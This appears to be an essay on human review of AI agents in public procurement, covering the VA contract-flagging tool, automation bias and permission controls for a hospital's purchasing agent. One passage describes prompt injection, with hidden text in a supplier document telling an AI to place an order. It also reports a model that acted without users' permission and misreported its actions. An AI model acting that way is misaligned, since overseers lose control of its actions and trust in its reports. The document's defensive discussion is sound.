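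The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia gave the list to VA employees with the munchable contracts at the top. He said nobody cancelled a contract "without human review" and VA staff later corrected the errors in contract values. But many people at the VA told ProPublica they could not see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia's tool, employees sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited the defence to a single sentence of 255 characters, about 40 words. These limits are evidence of the conditions at the VA that spring, but not of how it reviewed this list.

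VA officials said they had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in total. ProPublica found that at least two dozen contracts on the tool's list had been cancelled, including contracts for maintenance of a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research, blood sample analysis for a research project, and tools to measure and improve nursing care. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, cites the total of about 600 in its account of the tool, but that total covers all the VA's cancellations, whatever the reason for them.

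The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, replied that employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed each decision several times. He said the VA would not cancel work that served veterans, or work it could not do itself, without a contingency plan. It would typically end contracts that were wasteful, duplicative, or for work its own staff could do. He called the review a "commonsense precedent". Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told ProPublica that the VA's refusal to share information left no confidence that anyone had done the necessary checks. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's inspector general to investigate.

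These figures do not prove that the review failed. Fewer than 600 contracts had been cancelled overall, so at least 1,400 of the flagged contracts were still in force, either because employees had rejected the tool's advice or because they had not reached those contracts yet. There may also have been good reasons for the two dozen cancellations. An investigator would need the reviewers' notes to tell whether they had read the contracts or only the labels.

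### When human review makes a weak tool acceptable

Lavingia told ProPublica that he would never recommend running his code and following its output. Human review was supposed to make up for a tool its own author did not trust. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that governments too readily accept flawed tools because a person will review the output. In the 2021 draft, he surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and found evidence that people cannot do what the policies expect. He also argues that the promise of oversight legitimises flawed tools, because it reassures the public and lets agencies and vendors pass responsibility to front-line staff without fixing the tool.

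A later study, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), supports the point about reassurance. In two experiments, 7,651 people judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions, and they considered decisions by an algorithm less fair than decisions by a person. Having a person review the algorithm's recommendation closed the gap, though not completely in every group, even when that person barely examined it. A losing bidder might likewise take comfort from an official's signature without knowing how much the official had read.

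One reply to Green is that the evidence on human ability is mixed, since the law students in Los Angeles caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But that result is also consistent with his proposal. He would require an agency to show that a tool is appropriate and that its planned oversight works, and then to obtain public review and approval before using it. The Los Angeles researchers did test the reviewers with the assistant, and few agencies do this before announcing that a person will check everything.

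Others may reply that weak review is better than none, since an official who signs can answer questions, notice something odd and refuse. Procurement also required signatures long before AI, so nobody introduced them to excuse a tool. Green could accept these points and still object when an agency cites the signature as the reason a new agent is safe, because the signature is a safeguard only if the official has the means to find the agent's errors. The public approval procedure Green proposes makes sense for a tool that recommends cancelling hospital contracts, but it would be excessive for one that copies end dates into a spreadsheet.

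If the agency adopts a weak tool and the review fails, the reviewer may become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's failure. Elish argues that this protects the reputation of the technology and the people who built it, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve was stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out. The light only indicated that the plant had sent the signal to close the valve. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had no instrument that directly showed the valve's position. An agent's file could mislead an official in the same way if "source verified" beside a claim meant only that the link had opened.

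Lavingia told ProPublica that "humans are the ones terminating the contracts". This is legally correct, which is why the signer can face personal consequences. But the VA employees who received his list had not chosen the tool, written its instructions or set the 30-day deadline. If one of them wrongly cancelled a contract after reviewing it for only a few minutes, much of the blame would belong to whoever made those choices.

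### How much time does each claim get?

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent's file for the scanner contract has 300 pages with four checkable claims on each. A careful reviewer would have to check 1,200 claims, and would also need time for breaks and for thinking about the decision.

| Time the officer has | Time per claim |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 seconds |
| One working day (7 hours) | 21 seconds |
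| One working week (35 hours) | 1 minute 45 seconds |

The law students who used the AI assistant needed about 37 seconds per requirement, with the quotations already on the screen. At that speed, the officer would take more than 12 hours to check 1,200 claims. If only 40 of them mattered to the decision, the officer could spend over ten minutes on each in a single day. But someone has to identify those 40, and if the agent does it, the officer again depends on the agent's judgment.

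### Which remedies have been tested?

Reviewers can limit an agent's influence by forming their own view first. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, lists anchoring among the biases found in judges. Anchoring means being drawn towards a number one has already seen. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tried several ways of making participants think before relying on an AI's advice about ingredients for meals, including having them answer first. Participants then accepted wrong advice less often than when they received the advice with only an explanation. They still accepted some, and they liked these methods least.

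An evaluation board could easily do this with scores by having each member rate Anna Keller's response time before seeing the agent's 41 out of 100. The method would not work for a chronology, because an officer can't form a view of emails that only the agent has read. Members might also stick to their first view, as the police officers did when they followed only the advice that matched their intuition.

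Asking the agent to explain itself is a less reliable remedy. *AI Transparency Paradox* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues) tested explanations on 257 medical students making diagnoses. With an explanation, the students' accuracy rose by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If the AI were right nine times out of ten, explanations would still raise average accuracy by about 3.4 points, but they would make its errors harder to catch. A fluent explanation may make a claim more convincing without helping the reader check it, as a quotation from the source would.

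Checking the sources for a random sample of claims saves a lot of time, and the officer can calculate how likely the sample is to miss an error. If 12 of the 1,200 claims in the scanner file are wrong, a random sample of 120 has about a 72 per cent chance of including at least one of them. That is a fair test of whether the file as a whole was prepared carelessly. But if the justification depends on one false claim, the sample has only a 10 per cent chance of including it. The officer should therefore check every claim the justification depends on and sample the rest.

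The reviewer can look for omissions by sampling documents from the hospital's own files and asking whether the agent should have used them. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes work on software that points reviewers to omissions and unsupported claims in AI summaries. The reviewer would need to check the software's warnings too.

Planting known errors in the agent's work measures how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage to keep screeners alert. Laboratory work by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005 suggests why this might help. People searching images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. As agents improve and errors become rarer, reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of those that remain.

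The agency can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted errors and 12 real ones, the catch rate is 80 per cent, so the file probably had about 15 real errors and still has about three. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, but planted errors are often more obvious than a missing qualification. The agency must remove every planted error before anyone signs.

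Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested AI checkers rather than people by planting errors in 1,300 short legal excerpts. GPT-5 found 84.4 per cent of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are correct, was only 55 per cent. If both figures cover the same warnings, about six in ten warnings were false alarms. A contract specialist could use such a checker to find citations that need a second look, but not to confirm that a file is free of errors.

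Sanctions have not stopped people from submitting invented citations to courts. Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 filings that contained them, and the number was rising each year. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey have also had to withdraw rulings after litigants pointed out invented quotations and other errors, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank.

The evidence for limiting reviewers' workload is mostly indirect. Los Angeles court staff, with about four minutes per case, rejected none of the six seriously defective requests in the sample. The unaided students, with up to ten minutes, rejected about 73 per cent of the cases with similarly serious defects. But the students also had a checklist and fresh training, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to time. *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (University of Michigan's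 Ford School, 2025) quotes Green making a similar point about overseers with tight schedules and many cases.

There is better evidence that training raises productivity than that it helps people catch errors. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report randomly assigning 1,559 Pakistani judges to receive an AI assistant with training in its use, the assistant with only general technology training, or no assistant. At the median level of exposure, districts whose judges had the assistant and specific training resolved 6.3 per cent more cases, and appeals fell slightly. Those judges also used the assistant less for open-ended legal questions, where its answers are hard to check, and more for improving text. Appeals are only a rough measure of quality, since litigants can't appeal against an error nobody has noticed.

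## What should the agent hand over, and what should it be unable to do?

How much an official can check in a few hours depends heavily on how the agent arranges the file. Suppose the company that supplies a test kit to the hospital's laboratory closes on 31 August. The next morning, the laboratory manager drafts a request for a direct award to another company for 87,600 kits, a year's supply. The contracting officer asks the AI agent to assemble the evidence.

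The stock system shows 4,560 kits. The laboratory uses 240 a day, so they will last 19 days. The purchasing office estimates that the fastest competition would deliver new kits in 30 days, on 1 October. The laboratory needs 2,640 kits to cover the 11-day gap, and the manager has asked for 33 times that number.

### What goes in the file

The agent then finds a second record that conflicts with the stock system. According to the cold-store log, 1,200 of the kits expire at the end of 3 September. The laboratory will use only 720 kits by then, so 480 will expire unused.

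| | Stock system alone | Without the kits that will expire |
|---|---|---|
| Usable kits | 4,560 | 4,080 |
| Days of stock at 240 a day | 19 | 17 |
| First day without kits | 20 September | 18 September |
| Days uncovered before 1 October | 11 | 13 |
| Kits needed for those days | 2,640 | 3,120 |

The file should show both columns and explain the difference. If the log is right, the gap is 13 days, unless another hospital takes the expiring kits and replaces them later. A laboratory employee can resolve most of this by reading the dates on the boxes, so the agent should ask for that check instead of choosing between the records itself.

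Every fact in the file needs a source that the officer can open, and a note of any weakness in it.

| Fact | Source | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier has stopped deliveries | Its letter of 31 August | None found |
| The laboratory has 4,560 kits | Stock system, 1 September | Ignores expiry dates |
| 1,200 kits expire on 3 September | Cold-store log | Staff type in the dates by hand |
| The laboratory uses 240 kits a day | Test records, June to August | September may differ |
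| The purchasing office expects a competition to take 30 days | Its email of 1 September | Based on one past competition |

The wording of the last row matters because the purchasing office did estimate 30 days, but that estimate may turn out to be wrong.

The chronology should go back to the start of the supplier's contract, because one that began with the closure would hide the following:

- 12 May: the supplier delivers six days late.
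- 3 July: it delivers nine days late.
- 6 July: the laboratory manager emails the purchasing office to suggest finding a second supplier. The agent found no reply in the shared mailbox.
- 31 August: the supplier announces that it has closed.
- 1 September: the laboratory manager requests a direct award.

The July email belongs under a separate heading for evidence against urgency, because it suggests that the hospital could have planned better. The same heading should cover ways to manage without buying anything. The laboratory could use 240 kits a day until 3 September and then make the other 3,360 last 27 days, at about 124 a day. It would have to postpone about half its tests or send them elsewhere. It would be a mistake to divide the 4,080 usable kits evenly over 30 days, at 136 a day, because slowing down at once would waste more of the expiring kits. The agent should supply its calculations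 as a spreadsheet with visible formulas, so that the officer can find such a mistake or change an assumption, such as the date the competition opens. Each day's delay in opening it adds 240 kits to the shortage.

The file should also list the missing evidence and who could supply it. For example, the laboratory director could say how many of the 240 daily tests can wait. The agent also has no evidence on whether a neighbouring hospital could lend kits, or how long the laboratory would need to check another company's kit before using it for patients. If the file omits these questions, the 13-day gap will look more certain than it is.

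### Reporting without declaring

The last part of the file is a draft justification. The agent can write "the records show a gap of 11 to 13 days", because anyone can check that against the two records. It should not write "the urgency condition is met", because that is a determination, which also depends on how serious the harm would be and whether poor planning caused the shortage.

| Wording that reports | Wording that declares |
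|---|---|
| The records show a gap of 11 to 13 days | The urgency condition is met |
| The supplier delivered late in May and July | The hospital could not have planned for the closure |
| Three companies list the kit, and nobody has asked them about delivery | Only one company can deliver in time |
| 3,120 kits would cover 13 days at normal use | The hospital requires a year's supply |

Even the reporting sentence contains an assumption. There is a gap only if the laboratory keeps testing at the normal rate, so "at 240 tests a day" is worth adding. Adjectives can also contain a conclusion, as in "critical shortage" or "unavoidable delay". Fixed-rule software could highlight phrases such as "condition is met", but it would miss "the situation leaves no time for a competition", so a person still has to read the draft.

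The agent's draft might read:

> On 1 September the laboratory had 4,560 kits (stock system), of which 480 are likely to expire unused (cold-store log). At 240 tests a day, the remainder will last until 17 September. The purchasing office estimates delivery on 1 October if a competition opens today.
>
> Harm if the hospital waits for a competition: [contracting officer to complete]
>
> Whether better planning would have prevented the shortage: [contracting officer to complete]
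>
> Whether the exception applies, and why: [contracting officer to complete]
>
> Quantity, length of contract and companies to approach: [contracting officer to complete]

The blanks should require sentences. A box marked "urgent" would let the officer finish the form without giving a reason.

### What the official decides and writes

The contracting officer starts with the missing evidence. Laboratory staff check the boxes and confirm the expiry dates. The laboratory director says that 180 of the 240 daily tests affect treatment the same day, that no nearby laboratory can take them, and that the other 60 could wait until October.

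If the laboratory postpones 60 tests a day from 4 September, it needs only 1,500 more kits, but 1,620 tests will be late. If it postpones none, it needs 3,120 kits. The agent can work out both options in seconds, but the officer has to decide, with the director's advice, whether sparing patients those delays justifies buying another 1,620 kits without full competition.

The officer might then write:

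> I rely on the cold-store log, which staff have checked against the boxes. The laboratory director states that 180 tests a day affect same-day treatment and cannot go elsewhere. Losing them for 13 days would seriously injure the hospital's ability to treat patients. After the late deliveries in May and July, we should have looked for a second supplier. But I attribute the shortage mainly to the supplier's closure, which came without notice. I will ask all three companies that list the kit to offer delivery of 3,120 kits by 17 September. I reject the request for a year's supply, because a competition can meet that need from 1 October.

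A competitor could dispute several of these sentences, especially the one about the closure. An EU or UK official would find that one harder to defend, because the rules there depend on whether the buyer could have foreseen the emergency. Another US officer might read the same file and conclude that the hospital's own inaction caused the shortage. The agent could correct the officer's grammar or turn dictated notes into paragraphs, because the reasons would still be the officer's.

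The quantity also affects who must approve the purchase. At $40 a kit, 3,120 kits cost $124,800, and the interim US rules let the contracting officer certify the justification without anyone else's approval. A year's supply would cost about $3.5 million and need approval from the agency's advocate for competition.

### What the agent's account can do

The agent needs very little access to produce this file, and the hospital can block the rest.

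| Control | In the laboratory case | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The agent reads the stock, test and contract records, and writes only to a drafts folder | It misreads a record or leaves one out |
| No signing or payment credentials | Its account cannot open the signature, ordering or payment systems | An officer signs a bad draft |
| No outside messages | Staff send any enquiry that it drafts | Staff send the enquiry without reading it |
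| A named approver | The ordering system accepts approval only from the contracting officer's account | The officer approves without reading |
| Logs | Separate software records every version and edit | Nobody looks at the records |

The restriction on messages applies even to a simple question about delivery dates, because an agent that can email suppliers can also write "we accept your offer", which could bind a private hospital or draw a US agency into a dispute about payment. A careless question can also be expensive, because a supplier that learns the laboratory has 17 days of stock has less reason to offer a discount. The agent can safely send internal questions to a fixed list of colleagues.

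Withholding the agent's permission to order, sign or email suppliers is safer than giving it access to everything and instructing it not to do these things. A language model reads an instruction as text, alongside all the other text it is given. It usually follows the instruction but may misapply it in a long task. A supplier's document may also contain hidden text telling any AI system that reads it to place an order, an attack known as prompt injection. Permissions are enforced outside the model, so if the agent tries to place an order, the ordering system checks its account, finds no right to order, and rejects the order. According to Reuters' summary of a Wall Street Journal report (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*), OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 after internal tests in which it sometimes proceeded without users' permission and misreported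 its own actions.

Permissions don't restrict an agent that can act through someone else's account. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes "computer use" agents that operate a browser as a person would. If such an agent works in a browser where the contracting officer is logged in, it can do whatever the officer can do. The agent therefore needs its own account. Instructions are still useful for what permissions can't control, such as the wording of the draft.

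*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) also points out that technical controls determine which systems an agent can reach, but not the legal authority under which it acts. The paper proposes a system that registers each agent, links it to a legally responsible person, and checks its actions against digital legal terms as it works. Blycha and colleagues designed the system themselves and list empirical validation among the open questions. Such a system matters most for agents that make deals with other organisations' agents. The laboratory's agent makes no deals, so a written record of who runs it and who approves its work should normally be enough.

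### What the logs should record

The log should record the model version, the agent's instructions, each document the agent opened and each search it ran, including searches that found nothing. It should keep every draft and show who changed which words. If the agent's first draft gave 11 days and an employee changed that to 13 after checking the cold store, a later reader should be able to see both the change and the reason.

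Software that the agent can't alter should create the log, because the agent's own description of what it did is generated text and may be wrong. In *Evaluating contract bids with AI?*, Smalley also calls for a durable record of what a system actually did, not what its designers intended. He has a commercial interest in the subject because he works for Seekr, which sells AI to defence agencies. But he suggests a useful test of whether an agency could, without warning, produce the record of a decision made six months ago.

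In *TRAX*, the court put AI reports in the record because officials had considered them, so the log should also show which officials received each version. The log can show that the contracting officer had the cold-store log open for two minutes, but not that the officer understood it. The written conclusion is better evidence of understanding.

### How official guidance compares

The January version of Singapore's framework supports most of these controls. It recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires, tying the agent's identity to a person or department, and recording any delegation. In one of its examples, which closely resembles the laboratory case, an agent invents an inventory figure and other agents then order too much or too little stock. The authority updated the framework on 20 May with new practices and case studies, including some on automation bias,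 according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

The January framework is looser than the laboratory's design in two ways. First, an agent may carry out irreversible actions, such as payments and outside messages, once a human has approved them. Second, its rule of thumb is that users should not give an agent more power than they have themselves, which alone would not stop a contracting officer from giving an agent the power to sign contracts. The framework suits a company that may delegate buying as it likes. A US agency needs the stricter design because the agency's rules give signing authority only to people.

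IMDA also recommends short, clear approval requests, since people struggle with long logs and raw data. But a request as short as "Approve 3,120 kits, gap of 13 days?" would leave out the July email. The laboratory file could instead open with one page giving the gap, the conflict between the records, and the strongest evidence against urgency, with links to the sources.

Australia puts more emphasis on controlling an agent while it runs. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an addendum to the government's AI technical standard under which authorised staff can monitor agents in real time, intervene, and pause or stop them. The agency's *Agentic AI addendum background* also calls for rollback controls, which reverse an agent's changes. Rollback would restore a stock record that the agent had altered, but it would not recall an email or cancel a contract. Being able to stop the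 agent is also little help against a misleading file, because the agent has finished by the time the officer reads it.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* calls for stronger oversight and auditability. It says departments considering an agent should always consult on whether the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies. A department could not safely skip that step just because its agent only prepares files, since the preparation can determine the decision.

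In the US, the White House memorandum on high-impact AI could cover the laboratory's agent if the agent's file became a principal basis for a decision that significantly affected patients' health. The agency would still have to decide for itself which systems the agent may write to.

A hospital that gets its agent from a vendor can make the controls a condition of the contract, so advice on buying AI is relevant here. The AI Playbook, the UK government's general handbook on AI, has a "Buying AI" section. The Government Digital Service planned to update that section in April 2026, according to its *Guidance for AI adoption*. UK departments also have *AI Insights*, a series of technical guides on implementing AI safely and securely.

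*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) explains how to write such conditions. Its example is a clause requiring that a person can override every AI recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. The buyer then tests the requirement before accepting the system. The hospital could do this by telling the agent to order 3,120 kits and confirming that the ordering system rejects the order. The paper is conceptual and leaves practical trials for later, but it usefully points out that a poor interface or lack of time can make an existing control unusable.

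### Does a blank conclusion waste useful analysis?

An agent that has compared all the records may be able to suggest a better purchase than the officer would think of alone. A busy officer might see the 13-day gap and order exactly 3,120 kits. Because the 30-day estimate rests on a single past competition, the agent might recommend buying enough for five extra days, or 4,320 kits in total. US rules let contractors make recommendations, so there is no obvious legal reason to forbid an agent from making one.

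Leaving out the agent's recommendation doesn't make the file neutral, because the choice of facts can still hide a preference. An officer can dispute an open recommendation more easily than a hidden one.

These are good reasons to let the agent make a recommendation. But the recommendation should not go in the draft justification, where the officer could adopt it just by signing, or on the first page, where it would anchor the officer's judgment of everything after it.

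The hospital can keep the agent's analysis by having the agent put its recommendation in a separate document, labelled as AI advice. The officer first reads the evidence and records a first view of whether the exception applies, how many kits to buy, and what the main doubt is. The system then shows the officer the recommendation, which should include the best argument against it. The officer records the decision and any change of mind. In the laboratory case, the note might say that the officer had planned to buy 3,120 kits and raised this to 4,320 because the delivery estimate was weak.

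These notes would also help the agency measure the agent's influence. If officers' final decisions match the recommendation in 45 of 50 cases, they may be deferring to the agent or may just agree with it. If their first views already matched in 44 of those cases, the recommendation changed very little. If only 20 matched, the recommendation probably changed about 25 decisions, and the agency should check whether they improved. This measure would miss the influence of the agent's file, because the officers formed their first views from it. If the agent had missed the cold-store log, the first view and the recommendation would agree on the wrong number.

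The procedure takes extra time, and an officer in a hurry could type "urgent, see file" to unlock the advice. Requiring the officer to enter a quantity and a doubt makes that harder, but the officer could invent both. If the laboratory had only hours of stock left, the officer could reasonably open the recommendation at once and record that they did.
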